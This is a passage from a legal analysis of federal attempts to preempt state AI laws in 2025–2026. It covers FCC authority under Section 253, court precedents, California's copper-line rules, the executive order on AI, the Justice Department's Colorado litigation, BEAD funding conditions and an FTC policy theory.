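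Commissioner Anna Gomez returned to the point in June 2026, when the FCC proposed general rules on permits and fees for wireline networks. She wrote that "a plain reading of the text seems to suggest" that the agency may preempt case by case as it identifies individual state or local measures (Gomez 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*). She doubted that the FCC could use subsection (d) for "a blanket preemption," and asked commenters whether a court would accept the broader reading as the best one. She still voted to seek comment on the proposal.

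Gomez put her view tentatively, and she was writing about rules on permits and fees, not a declaratory ruling on AI. But the statute's text supports her. "Such statute" refers to a law that the FCC has already found unlawful, and the agency can't limit preemption to "the extent necessary" without looking at what that law says.

Gomez makes another textual argument in her statement, which matters less for AI. Subsection (d) mentions violations of subsections (a) and (b) but not (c), which protects local control of streets. She cites legislative history suggesting that Congress omitted (c) on purpose, to keep disputes over streets and fees local. The omission could affect a city that attached AI conditions to a street permit, but hardly any of the laws on the attorneys general's list.

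The FCC's best reply is that "any statute" can include several statutes at once, and that Congress gave it general authority to make rules carrying out the Communications Act, which includes Section 253. A court could accept part of this argument by letting the FCC interpret subsection (a) in general terms, but requiring a separate proceeding under subsection (d) before the agency stops a state from enforcing a particular law.

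That seems to be the best reading of the statute, and it is close to what the FCC said it was doing in 2018. The FCC planned to apply its interpretation in later proceedings under subsection (d), and it told two of its bureaus to handle petitions about local freezes quickly. On this reading, a declaratory ruling on AI would only state the FCC's views, and every state AI law would remain in force until the FCC or a court ruled on it individually.

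### How far courts would have to follow a ruling

Until recently, the FCC's stated views could carry great weight in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) attributes this to the Hobbs Act, under which only federal appeals courts may "determine the validity" of most FCC orders and challengers have 60 days to file. Many trial judges concluded that after the 60 days they had to accept the FCC's interpretation, even if they thought it was wrong.

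The Supreme Court rejected that view in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* on June 20, 2025. A chiropractic practice had sued McKesson, a health care company, over unsolicited faxes. The ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court rules Hobbs Act does not bind district courts* (2025) reports that the FCC had found that the federal ban on junk faxes doesn't cover faxes received only through online services. The Court had to decide whether the trial judge was required to follow that finding.

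In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, six justices held that trial judges in civil enforcement cases must decide for themselves what a statute means, while giving the agency's interpretation "appropriate respect," according to SCOTUSblog's summary. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson.

Suppose the FCC declared state limits on rent-setting software unlawful under Section 253(a), and a state sued a software company for violating its limit. The company would cite the FCC's ruling in its defense. The judge would consider the FCC's reasons but would still have to decide whether the state's law prohibits telecommunications service, and would almost certainly find that it doesn't.

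*McLaughlin* concerned a federal statute and a federal trial court. It doesn't directly address state courts, where states often enforce their consumer laws. But it would be odd if a state judge had to accept an FCC interpretation that a federal judge could reject.

An order against a named law under subsection (d) would be harder to ignore than an FCC opinion because it would forbid the state to enforce that law. A state that didn't challenge the order within the 60 days might be unable to contest it later, and it is unclear how far *McLaughlin* would help.

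The states also wouldn't have to wait for a lawsuit to challenge a declaratory ruling. They could ask an appeals court within 60 days to set it aside, as Portland and many other local governments did in 2018. An early challenge carries some risk, because if the appeals court upheld the ruling, its decision would bind trial judges in that circuit as precedent.

An FCC ruling could hurt states even if it bound no court. Companies would cite it in settlement talks, and legislators might drop bills they expected to be challenged in court. In 2018, the FCC said it expected states and cities to repeal existing freezes and not adopt new ones, although it had not struck any down. But it said only that its interpretation would "inform" court decisions, which is roughly the role such an interpretation has after *McLaughlin*.

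### What notice the law requires

In the December filing, the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, et al. call paragraph 53 "simply too vague to be actionable." They complain that the FCC did not define AI, name a state law or identify any effect on telecommunications service. All three complaints are accurate. Whether they amount to a legal defect depends on what the FCC does next, because the Administrative Procedure Act has different requirements for different kinds of agency action:

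- For a rule with the force of law, the agency must publish the substance of its proposal or describe the subjects and issues involved. It must then take comments and explain its decision. The final rule can differ from the proposal, but it has to be a "logical outgrowth" of it, meaning that the public could reasonably have seen the change coming.
- For an interpretive rule, which only states the agency's understanding of existing law, the Act requires no advance notice or comment period unless another statute does.
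- For an adjudication, which includes a declaratory order, the Act doesn't require the public notice that it requires for rules. But if the FCC wants to preempt a law under Section 253(d), that subsection separately requires notice and comment.

The states are wrong to suggest that the Act always required more notice than the FCC gave. The agency could call its ruling an interpretation and argue that it owed the public no notice, but it would then have to accept that the ruling has no binding force of its own. If it instead claimed to void state laws outright, a court would disregard the label and ask whether the FCC had followed the procedure for a binding rule or for preemption under subsection (d).

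The objection is also premature in the wireline docket. The FCC has only opened an inquiry there, so it is hard to fault the agency for not describing a proposal it hasn't made. The states have a real complaint only if the FCC goes straight from the inquiry to a binding ruling, and paragraph 56 gave them some reason to fear that it would.

### The cases the states cite

Most of the cases the states cite on notice are not about notice. In *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021), the D.C. Circuit reviewed an FCC inquiry into the agency's limits on radio-frequency radiation from phones and other wireless equipment. The FCC had opened the inquiry in 2013 and closed it in 2019 without changing the limits. It lost because it had not adequately explained why the limits protect people against harms other than cancer, not because it gave poor notice. The states correctly cite the case for the point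 that the Administrative Procedure Act applies when an agency closes an inquiry. They dropped it from their January filing, where it would have been even less relevant because the wireless docket is a rulemaking.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside FCC orders that found Fox and ABC in violation of indecency rules for airing swearing and brief nudity. The Court held that the networks had no fair warning, because the FCC had applied a stricter policy that it announced only after the broadcasts. That principle protects people from punishment under rules they couldn't have known about, but the FCC was not proposing to punish any state for passing an AI law.

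*Georgia v. Wheeler* (2019) is much more useful to the states. A federal judge in Georgia reviewed a 2015 rule on which waters the Clean Water Act protects. She found that the agencies' vague proposal had not given the public notice of "a total shift" in one of the rule's definitions. If the FCC went from a single question about AI to a final rule against state AI laws, the states could make the same complaint.

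That argument is stronger against the wireless notice, which is formally a proposal for rules. In the States of California, Colorado, et al. filing of January 2026, the attorneys general make it in nearly the same words they had used about the wireline inquiry. They could have emphasized the difference between the two documents more. In the wireless notice, the FCC had begun a rulemaking without proposing any rule on AI, so the public had no proposed wording on AI to comment on.

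But the wireless notice is also more specific about its subject, because the FCC asked about state rules on the AI tools that mobile operators use to run their networks. The Act lets an agency describe "subjects and issues" instead of a draft rule, so a final rule limited to network tools might survive. In *City of Portland*, the Ninth Circuit took a lenient view of a rule on utility poles. The FCC had asked for ideas on letting companies prepare poles for new equipment themselves, some commenters suggested letting them work on the whole pole, and the agency agreed. The judges called the rule "at the very least" a logical outgrowth of the notice, although the utilities had forfeited the objection by raising it only in a footnote.

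However, nobody reading questions about how mobile operators manage their networks would expect the FCC to strike down state laws on chatbots or bans on rent-setting software.

The FCC could reply that everyone understood the question well enough to answer it. Trade groups argued for preemption, privacy groups argued against it, and the attorneys general listed dozens of laws and bills. Courts can also overlook a procedural mistake that harmed no one. But the states never had a chance to defend a particular law. If the FCC had said it was considering Oregon's privacy law, for example, Oregon could have shown how rarely residents use the law against phone companies, or why consumers need it.

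The FCC could cure these problems with a new notice. The agency would have to say which AI systems it means, identify the state laws at issue, explain how each one hinders carriers, and give the states time to answer. The attorneys general more or less concede this when they write in a heading that the FCC's process "cannot be cured based on the current notice."

### The missing evidence

A new notice would not by itself give the FCC any evidence. The states raise this lack of evidence only in a footnote citing *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), but it is a stronger argument than their complaint about notice. Under that case, an agency must examine the relevant facts and explain how they support its decision. The federal auto safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court overturned the decision because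 the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone and had been too quick to dismiss the benefits of automatic belts.

The FCC met that standard in 2018 because it had evidence in its record. AT&T told the agency that it had installed no small antennas in Portland, Oregon, because the city charged $7,500 to attach each one and a recurring fee of $3,500 to $5,500. The FCC also found that some localities kept renewing "temporary" bans on construction. The cities argued that the FCC had to show an actual prohibition before it could preempt. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but only because the FCC had made "factual findings" that certain local practices were materially inhibiting 5G.

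The FCC has no comparable evidence for AI, because the trade groups did not show that any law they named had hindered a carrier. The agency can ask again more clearly, but commenters can't supply evidence of harm that hasn't happened.

*State Farm* also forbids an agency to rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. The FCC might try to justify a ruling by the cost of fifty different AI laws or the need for the United States to lead in AI. Both are serious policy concerns, but neither is the test in Section 253(a).

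The best precedent for the FCC is *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), in which the Supreme Court unanimously let the agency relax its limits on media ownership despite limited data about the effect on women and minority owners. The Court said that agencies have no general duty to conduct their own studies and may make reasonable predictions from the evidence they have. The FCC could likewise predict that state AI laws will slow the construction and improvement of networks. But in *Prometheus* the agency had some evidence and had asked for more, while a prediction about state AI laws would rest mostly on the trade groups' speculation.

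A narrow ruling against laws that require human approval of call routing would need less evidence, since the harm is obvious. But no commenter identified a state with such a law, so the ruling would have nothing to preempt. If a state does pass one, carriers could document the delays and the services they had to withdraw, and the FCC could open a proceeding against that law under subsection (d).

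## What the FCC did after the filings

In June 2026, the FCC issued a notice in the wireline docket proposing rules on permits and fees. The notice contained no proposal, question or comment about state AI laws. But the FCC did pursue the other example it had given in paragraph 53, state rules that require carriers to keep offering old-fashioned voice service. In November it overrode parts of California's rules.

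### The wireline proposal

On June 25, 2026, the FCC (2026) announced that all three commissioners had approved the notice. The FCC proposed to give states and localities 120 days to act on every permit and agreement that a company needs for a particular use of a public right-of-way. If a government missed that deadline, the FCC would presume that it had effectively prohibited service in violation of Section 253(a). The government could rebut the presumption, and the FCC asked whether a complex project or an incomplete application should be enough to do so.

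Commenters who wanted a deadline had suggested between 30 and 150 days. The FCC says it chose a number toward the top of that range because it was trying to identify when delay becomes prohibitive, not how long a review should take. The same reasoning would help the states if the FCC applied it to AI, because a law can make a carrier's work slower or more expensive than it should be without prohibiting it.

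The company would not get the permit automatically if a deadline were missed. It would still have to petition the FCC under subsection (d) or go to court, but judges disagree about whether companies can sue under Section 253.

The FCC also proposed to limit fees to roughly what a particular permit costs the government. It would set "safe harbor" amounts presumed lawful, but it suggested no figures because commenters had not sent the data it wanted. Equipment that a company provides for free would count toward the limit. If the limit were $3,000 and a city made a company install $1,200 of extra conduit, the city could charge only $1,800 more unless it proved that its costs were higher. The FCC also included its proposed rule on commingled facilities in the notice.

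The Federal Register published a summary of the proposal on August 7. The FCC's *Comment Due Dates Set for the Build America* (2026) gave September 21 as the deadline for comments and November 5 for replies.

### Where AI appears in the notice

The document mentions AI only twice. The FCC cites Connect AI, one of the groups that had supported preempting state AI laws, but only about lines that carry several services. In her attached statement, Gomez writes that the United States needs reliable, fast networks to lead the world in AI. Carr writes about permits, fees and abandoned equipment and does not mention AI.

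In the notice, the FCC also summarizes its September 2025 inquiry. It lists the questions it asked about delays, fees, payment in kind, mixed-use lines and its own authority. For other kinds of state and local requirements, it cites paragraph 54 of the inquiry, which asked for specific laws, and omits paragraph 53. It cites dozens of comments from companies and local governments, but not the attorneys general's filing.

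The FCC says it is "evaluating allegations in the record concerning certain specific state and local government requirements" to decide whether to open a preemption proceeding on its own initiative. It doesn't name the requirements, but INCOMPAS had named five AI laws, so one of them could in theory be under review.

Permits and fees are much more likely candidates for preemption because companies gave the FCC details about them. T-Mobile described an Ohio city where 13 departments and 70 people review a single fiber application. USTelecom, a trade group for broadband companies, reported that a Minnesota city wanted nearly $30,000 in fees for one block. The FCC cites INCOMPAS repeatedly in the notice, but only on permits, fees or the lines themselves.

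The proposal could still affect an AI rule indirectly, such as the AI-safety review of fiber huts (small buildings for network equipment) that INCOMPAS had warned about. The FCC asked whether its 120-day limit should cover fiber huts and other facilities outside the public right-of-way. If the limit covers them, a city whose AI-safety review takes five months would presumptively violate Section 253(a). A five-month traffic study would have the same result, because the presumption would depend on how long the review takes, whatever its subject.

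The passage on legal authority matters more to the attorneys general. In it, the FCC tentatively concluded that its power to address effective prohibitions "is not limited to case-by-case consideration" of particular laws, a position Gomez doubts. If the FCC adopts that position in final rules and a court upholds it, the agency would have a better basis for a general ruling on AI than it had in 2025. But the final rules almost certainly could not cover state AI laws, because that would not be a logical outgrowth of a notice about permits and fees.

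The FCC was more cautious about individual petitions. It dropped a plan to let its Wireline Competition Bureau decide new and novel petitions under subsection (d), according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A petition against a state AI law would certainly be novel, so the commissioners would probably have to vote on it themselves.

### What local governments said

The notice contained nothing on AI for the attorneys general to respond to, so any who filed again would have been commenting on permits and fees. Cities had already contested both in response to the 2025 inquiry, and the FCC describes their objections at length.

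Ann Arbor and the League of Oregon Cities made the best textual argument against a deadline. In Section 332(c)(7), Congress told local governments to act on wireless applications "within a reasonable period of time," but it put no such requirement in Section 253. If the words "have the effect of prohibiting" already let the FCC set deadlines, Congress had no need to add the requirement for wireless. The FCC suggested in reply that Congress may have wanted a more specific standard for wireless sites.

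Dallas warned that it might have to raise property taxes to replace lost fees. The FCC called claims of lost revenue speculative because it had not yet set any safe harbor amounts. It also said that any change to local budgets would result from obeying the statute. Other local governments objected less. Schaumburg, Illinois, supported reasonable deadlines if they began to run only once an application was complete, and Tucson was more worried about caps on fees than about tying fees to costs.

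On June 18, a week before the vote, a lawyer representing local governments wrote to the FCC that companies often obtain permits they never use. The city of Arlington, for example, received 609 applications a year for wireline work in its streets, but companies completed only 447 of the projects. In a section added to the final text, the FCC cited the letter and asked how to make companies build promptly once they have a permit.

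After the FCC published the proposal, the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned electric utilities, also planned to file comments against it. The association said its comments would rely on another section of the Communications Act, which exempts municipal utilities from federal rules on pole attachments.

### The wireless docket

The wireless notice's AI questions were more detailed but seem to have produced even less. On July 14, 2026, the FCC (2026) published a long list of achievements from the first year of its "Build America" agenda. The list includes the wireline proposal, new rules on copper lines and utility poles, and a separate proposal to cut back environmental and historic reviews of wireless projects. It contains no order or further notice from docket 25-276, and nothing on state AI laws.

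Carr's office wants credit for this agenda, so it is unlikely to have left out an order on cell towers. The FCC had therefore probably not acted on the AI questions by mid-July, six months after the January filing. It had not necessarily rejected the idea, because an agency can leave a rulemaking open for years. The same list of achievements includes closing 2,144 dormant dockets.

### California's copper lines

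Much more happened that year with old-fashioned voice service, the other example in paragraph 53. Phone companies want to retire their copper lines, which are expensive to maintain and too slow for competitive broadband. Daily Journal's *Federal approval, state authority and the future of California landlines* explains that a carrier generally needs FCC approval to discontinue a telecommunications service. California's "carrier of last resort" rules also require AT&T to get the state's approval before withdrawing basic phone service.

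On March 26, 2026, in a separate proceeding, the FCC adopted an order that made it easier for carriers to retire copper lines and the services on them. The order also addressed state requirements that a carrier keep an old service after the FCC has approved ending it. The FCC (2026) said in a news release that such requirements "conflict with federal law and are subject to preemption." Gomez and her two colleagues all voted for the order.

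The FCC invited companies to ask for preemption if a state rule hindered them, and AT&T did so on May 20. It requested a declaration against "any California law or regulation that interferes with or otherwise conditions" its plans (quoted in FCC, 2026). AT&T also sued in federal court, arguing that California's "monopoly-era" rules make it keep offering a service the FCC has let it phase out (AT&T, 2026).

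On June 29, the FCC cleared AT&T to end copper voice service at more than 184,000 locations in California, but the state had not given its approval. On November 20, the FCC ruled that AT&T didn't need the state's approval, and this time Gomez dissented. A Benton Institute summary on the website of TURN, a California consumer group that opposed AT&T, describes the order as preempting a list of requirements set by the California Public Utilities Commission. AT&T had asked for a broader declaration against "any California law."

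*California Mulling its Options After FCC Partially Blocks State Copper Rules* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the FCC was using, for the first time, the preemption authority it had claimed in March. California had sued by November 30, according to *California Sues FCC Over Copper Preemption Order* (Neenan, 2026).

The CPUC had already asked the Ninth Circuit in June to throw out the March order as "arbitrary, capricious, and an abuse of discretion," according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Regulator Suing FCC Over Copper Preemption Rule* (2026). That petition was brief, but the CPUC had made its case more fully in November 2025, while the FCC was still considering the order. It argued that the FCC could not displace California's power to protect its residents unless the Communications Act made this "unmistakably clear." The attorneys general made the same argument from *Gregory v. Ashcroft*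 a month later. The CPUC also said its rules do not require copper, only that customers keep access to certain basic elements of phone service, whatever technology provides them.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who signed both AI filings, was among the California lawyers who made related arguments in opposing AT&T's request for a preliminary injunction in its own lawsuit. In their brief, which the CPUC has published, they argue that the rules don't stop AT&T from closing its old phone service to new customers. They also invoke the presumption against preemption and argue that Congress never authorized the FCC to preempt rules like these. The state will presumably make similar arguments about the November order.

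The presumption against preemption may help California more than it helps the states defending AI laws under Section 253. The Supreme Court set it aside in *Franklin* for express preemption clauses, but the FCC's March release relied on a conflict with the agency's own approvals. The claim that the rules don't require copper is harder to assess. There would be little conflict if AT&T could satisfy the state with a wireless replacement. But Broadband Breakfast's *California Versus FCC on State Copper Rules + World Radio Congress Spectrum Positions* (2026) notes that California is less willing than the FCC to accept wireless coverage as an adequate replacement, so AT&T could still need the state's permission after getting the FCC's.

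### Why copper went further than AI

In the copper case, the FCC could point to specific California rules from which AT&T had sought relief, and AT&T could identify the customers and equipment involved. Nobody petitioned the FCC in this way to preempt Colorado's AI law or New York City's hiring audit law. The trade groups had only named those laws in general comments.

The link to telecommunications service was also much closer. A rule on when AT&T may stop selling phone service directly concerns phone service, while hardly any of the state AI laws do.

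Congress requires carriers to get the FCC's approval before they discontinue a service, so a state that blocks an approved discontinuance contradicts the FCC's decision. But the FCC doesn't approve the AI tools that carriers use, so a state that restricts those tools doesn't contradict any FCC decision. To preempt a state AI law, the FCC would probably have to show that the law violates Section 253(a), which is much harder than showing a conflict with its own decision.

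The copper case also gives the states some reason to worry. The FCC announced a general position in March, invited companies to bring it cases, received AT&T's petition in May and overrode the state's rules in November. It could try the same with AI, starting with the kind of declaratory ruling the attorneys general asked it not to issue. The ruling might change little on its own, but companies would learn from it what to put in their petitions.

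### Whether the filings made a difference

In December 2025, the attorneys general urged the FCC not to preempt state AI laws. Six months later, the FCC proposed rules in the wireline docket that did not mention those laws. It gave no reason for dropping the AI question, and could easily have dropped it even without their filing.

The simplest explanation is probably the lack of evidence about AI. Carr's priorities may also explain it, since his statements on the wireline notices were about construction from the start. The White House had also given the FCC a different way to approach AI by asking it to consider a federal AI disclosure standard.

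The filings may still have helped. They showed the FCC that a ruling on AI would face organized opposition from more than 20 states, and they set out many of the arguments those states could make in court. An agency with other work to do might reasonably decide that a weak case wasn't worth pursuing. On copper, though, the FCC had a stronger case and went ahead despite California's objections, which included the same clear-statement argument.

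The FCC cited the cities' letter about unused permits and added questions in response. The wireline notice contains no comparable evidence that the attorneys general influenced the FCC. The FCC did not withdraw its AI question or accept that Section 253 does not preempt state AI laws, and its tentative view that it can act against more than one law at a time is the opposite of what the attorneys general wanted.

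## The executive order and other federal routes to override state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the FCC's chairman to look into a national disclosure rule for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. Such a rule would differ from preemption under Section 253, which only lets the FCC remove a state law that blocks telecommunications service, without replacing it.

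This changes the legal question a good deal. A California law, for example, requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. To override it under Section 253, the FCC would have to find that publishing a summary prevents or seriously hinders someone from providing phone service, and it's hard to see how anyone could prove that. To displace the law with a federal standard, the FCC wouldn't have to show any effect on phone service, but it would need authority from Congress to tell AI developers what to disclose, and its rule would have to conflict with California's.

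The order itself displaces no state law, because a president can't repeal one. Alan Butler, the executive director of EPIC, wrote four days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws," according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Trump's instructions, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), are addressed only to federal officials, who must carry them out "consistent with applicable law." Each official therefore has to find a legal basis outside the order.

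### What the order asks of the FCC

Section 6 of the order requires the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on whether the agency should create a national "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. He has 90 days from when the Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws. Commerce was due to publish the list by March 11, 2026. If it had done so that day, the FCC would have had until June 9.

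Commerce missed the deadline, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the list was still outstanding. The FCC's 90 days had therefore not begun. At a Senate hearing on December 17, 2025, the date on the states' first filing, Chairman Carr had already said of the order, "We're going to initiate a proceeding. We're open-minded on where that goes," FedScoop reported.

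The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's main attempts at preemption listed the order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but nothing from the FCC. The FCC is most likely still waiting for Commerce's list. In September the department still hadn't said which states would lose broadband money over their AI laws, a decision that depends on the list.

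A late list doesn't stop the FCC from acting. The order sets only a deadline for opening an inquiry, so Carr could have opened one at any time. Doing so would have committed him to very little, because the order requires the FCC only to determine "whether" to adopt a standard, and an inquiry that ended without a rule would satisfy it.

### The power a disclosure standard would need

The FCC would need legal authority over AI developers to bind a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the executive order's instructions cannot replace that authority.

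The advocacy group Public Knowledge had already searched the Communications Act for such a grant and found none. Its article *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* predates the order and covers preemption generally, but most of the analysis also applies to a disclosure standard. Carr had publicly relied on Section 253, which he said reaches state laws that prohibit "modern infrastructure," but those words aren't in the section. Even if they were, Section 253 would let the FCC strike down a state's disclosure law, not write one of its own.

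The other possible sources of FCC authority are not much stronger. Section 201(b) forbids unjust and unreasonable practices, but only in telecommunications service. Section 303 gives the FCC broad power over radio, which has little to do with how a company documents an AI model. Section 1302 directs the agency to encourage advanced telecommunications, but the FCC decided in its 2018 broadband order that this was a statement of policy that gave it no new power. The agency could reverse that position again, but it would then have to persuade judges, who no longer defer to its reading of the law, that getting broadband to rural homes depends on what AI developers disclose.

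The remaining option is ancillary authority, the FCC's power to take steps necessary to carry out a specific duty. Public Knowledge cites two D.C. Circuit decisions that limit it. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the court rejected a rule requiring television sets to follow copy-protection signals, because the FCC's power did not extend to what a device does after it has received a broadcast. In *MPAA v. FCC* (2002), it rejected a rule requiring broadcasters to add spoken descriptions for blind viewers, because Congress had not authorized the FCC to require that content. Developers train and test a model months before any user's question crosses a network, so a rule about training data seems at least as far removed from transmission as the rule on television sets.

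Public Knowledge also argues that AI isn't an information service any more, because it reaches users over broadband, which no longer counts as telecommunications. This argument seems too clever, and it makes no difference here, because the FCC lacks general power over AI developers whether or not AI is an information service.

The FCC's best precedent is probably the disclosure rule for broadband providers that it kept in 2018. It based the rule on its duty to report to Congress about barriers facing small businesses, including small providers of information services. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Mozilla v. FCC*, even though the FCC had little other power to regulate broadband providers. But those companies ran communications networks, and Congress has since replaced that reporting duty with one about competition in the communications marketplace.

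*Mozilla* would also limit how much such a rule could preempt, since the court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state broadband rules. Disclosure rules seldom conflict, because a company can usually file a short federal report and a longer one in California. To preempt California's requirement, the FCC would have to bar states from requiring more disclosure than it does, which is close to what the court refused to allow.

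### Which of the states' arguments carry over

The attorneys general's argument about information services is stronger against a disclosure standard than against Section 253. The FCC can use Section 253 without having power over AI, but a state law can't conflict with a federal disclosure standard unless the FCC has validly imposed one on AI developers, and the states say it can't. The clear-statement rule also applies here, because setting national rules for AI models would be a major power to infer from a statute about telephones and radio.

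The argument about effective prohibition would become mostly irrelevant. Nobody would have to show that California's training-data law had hindered a phone company, so the trade groups' failure to produce an example would no longer matter. The argument would matter again only if the FCC tried to base the standard on Section 253. The states would also lose their complaint about vague notices, at least at first, because the FCC would have to issue a new notice and could make it as specific as it wanted.

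An FCC disclosure standard would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the agency has the authority. I think the FCC would probably lose on that point, though the 2018 disclosure rule gives it an argument.

### The Justice Department and Colorado

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department created it on January 9, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The firm understood the order to mean that the task force would choose its targets from Commerce's list, which would come first. The task force relies on the Constitution and existing federal law, so it needs no new power from Congress, but it has to convince a judge.

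The order's first ground is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That is a hard case to make against a law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike. As Public Knowledge notes, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even if farmers raised them in other states.

In its first case, the department relied on the Equal Protection Clause instead. On April 24, 2026, it joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to block Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department argued that the law violates the clause both by compelling developers to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics and by letting them discriminate to promote diversity. The states' FCC filings contain no answer to this claim,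 because it doesn't depend on any agency's authority. A court that accepted it would strike down the law even if the FCC had no power over AI.

No court has decided the claim. The defendant was Philip Weiser, the Colorado attorney general who led both FCC filings. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that he joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking to suspend the deadlines because legislators might soon change the law. A magistrate judge granted the request on April 27. The order of the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) requires xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado finishes writing rules under the law or any replacement. Colorado can't penalize companies for violations that occur before the court rules on the injunction or within 14 days after the ruling.

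Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, about six weeks before the original law was due to take effect. Broadband Breakfast describes it as a notice-based law and quotes EPIC's criticism that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements." The replacement does not necessarily end xAI's lawsuit, because the court's schedule expressly covers a replacement law and xAI could still amend its complaint to challenge the new version.

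Colorado's legislators had amended the law before xAI sued, so they might well have rewritten it anyway. But a pending federal lawsuit gives a state a reason to accept a milder law, and the administration got much of what it wanted from Colorado without winning a ruling.

### Broadband money

The order also puts conditions on federal money. Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The Commerce Department's telecommunications arm, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), expects to have $21 billion left, partly because it reduced the cost of construction. Trump told Commerce to deny states with AI laws on its "onerous" list any "non-deployment funds," the money left for uses other than building networks. He also told other agencies to consider similar conditions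 on their discretionary grants, including requiring a state to agree not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money.

The BEAD funding condition doesn't preempt state law, because a state that turns down the money keeps its law and a company can't cite the condition as a defense. The condition relies on Congress's spending power, which Congress exercised in the BEAD statute, so the question is whether that statute lets NTIA add a condition about AI. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court said that conditions on federal money must be unambiguous and related to the purpose of the spending. The 2021 BEAD statute doesn't mention state AI laws.

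To supply the missing connection, the order requires NTIA to explain how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens BEAD construction and the growth of AI applications that use fast networks. INCOMPAS had made nearly the same claim to the FCC but gave no example of a project that a state AI law had stopped. Trump limited the condition to what federal law allows, and federal law may allow little of it.

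NTIA was supposed to issue the condition by March 11, 2026. On September 3 it announced that states could spend some of the leftover money on another round of construction, but it put off guidance on other uses (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). That guidance will have to specify which states lose money over their AI laws. Four weeks later, six senators led by Jeanne Shaheen (D-N.H.) and Susan Collins (R-Maine) were still asking for it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). The delay itself may put some pressure on states, because a legislature considering an AI bill can't tell whether passing it would cost the state millions of dollars.

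### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Trump asked it to explain when that ban overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs." On July 1, 2026, nearly four months late, the commission voted 2-0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would consider a company deceptive if it steered its model's answers toward an undisclosed objective, such as an ideological one, when users expect the model to serve their own objectives. Under this theory, a company can't obey a state law that requires such steering without deceiving its customers. In its news release, the FTC gave Colorado's AI Act as its example and called it "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal regulation.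 A company could not use its compliance with the state law as a defense.

In comments on July 31, EPIC responded that "the FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law," according to Broadband Breakfast. That is right about the FTC's statement, which would not be a rule or bind any court. But it doesn't fully answer the FTC's theory, which is that Congress's own ban on deception displaces the state law and the FTC is only pointing this out. A company could make the same argument to a judge without the FTC's statement. The FTC is also better placed than the FCC in one respect, because Section 5 already covers deceptive claims by AI companies.

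Another weakness in the theory is that a company can comply with the statement through disclosure, although the bar is high, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. A company could adjust its model as a state requires, clearly tell users that it did, and satisfy both the state law and the statement. A state law that allows this disclosure doesn't force anyone to deceive. Spencer Fane also says that the statement names Colorado's revised act, SB 26-189. If that act mostly requires companies to notify people, it is an odd example of a law that makes AI models give false answers.

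The statement was still only a proposal in late November. No court had ruled on the theory.

### What the attorneys general told Congress

In both FCC filings, the attorneys general asked the agency to wait for Congress. If Congress passed a clear law, nearly all of their legal arguments would no longer apply, because Congress can regulate a national AI market and declare that its law overrides state laws. They would still have a policy argument, which they have already made to Congress directly. In May 2025, 40 of them opposed the ten-year ban, which the Senate voted 99-1 to remove from a budget bill that July. When some lawmakers wanted to revive the idea in November, 36 attorneys general wrote again to oppose it.

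A moratorium is the simplest kind of preemption because it stops states from enforcing their laws and doesn't have to replace them with federal protections. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress the legislative framework that the order had called for, which went beyond a moratorium by proposing a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt conflicting state laws. Axios called the four-page framework more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and EPIC described it as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

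The order barred the White House from recommending that Congress preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI, or most laws on data centers. Those exclusions don't apply to Commerce's list or to the FCC's disclosure standard. On paper, then, the agencies could target state laws that the White House could not ask Congress to preempt.

### Ceilings, floors and the FRONTIER Act

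A federal standard can be either a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets them require more but not less.

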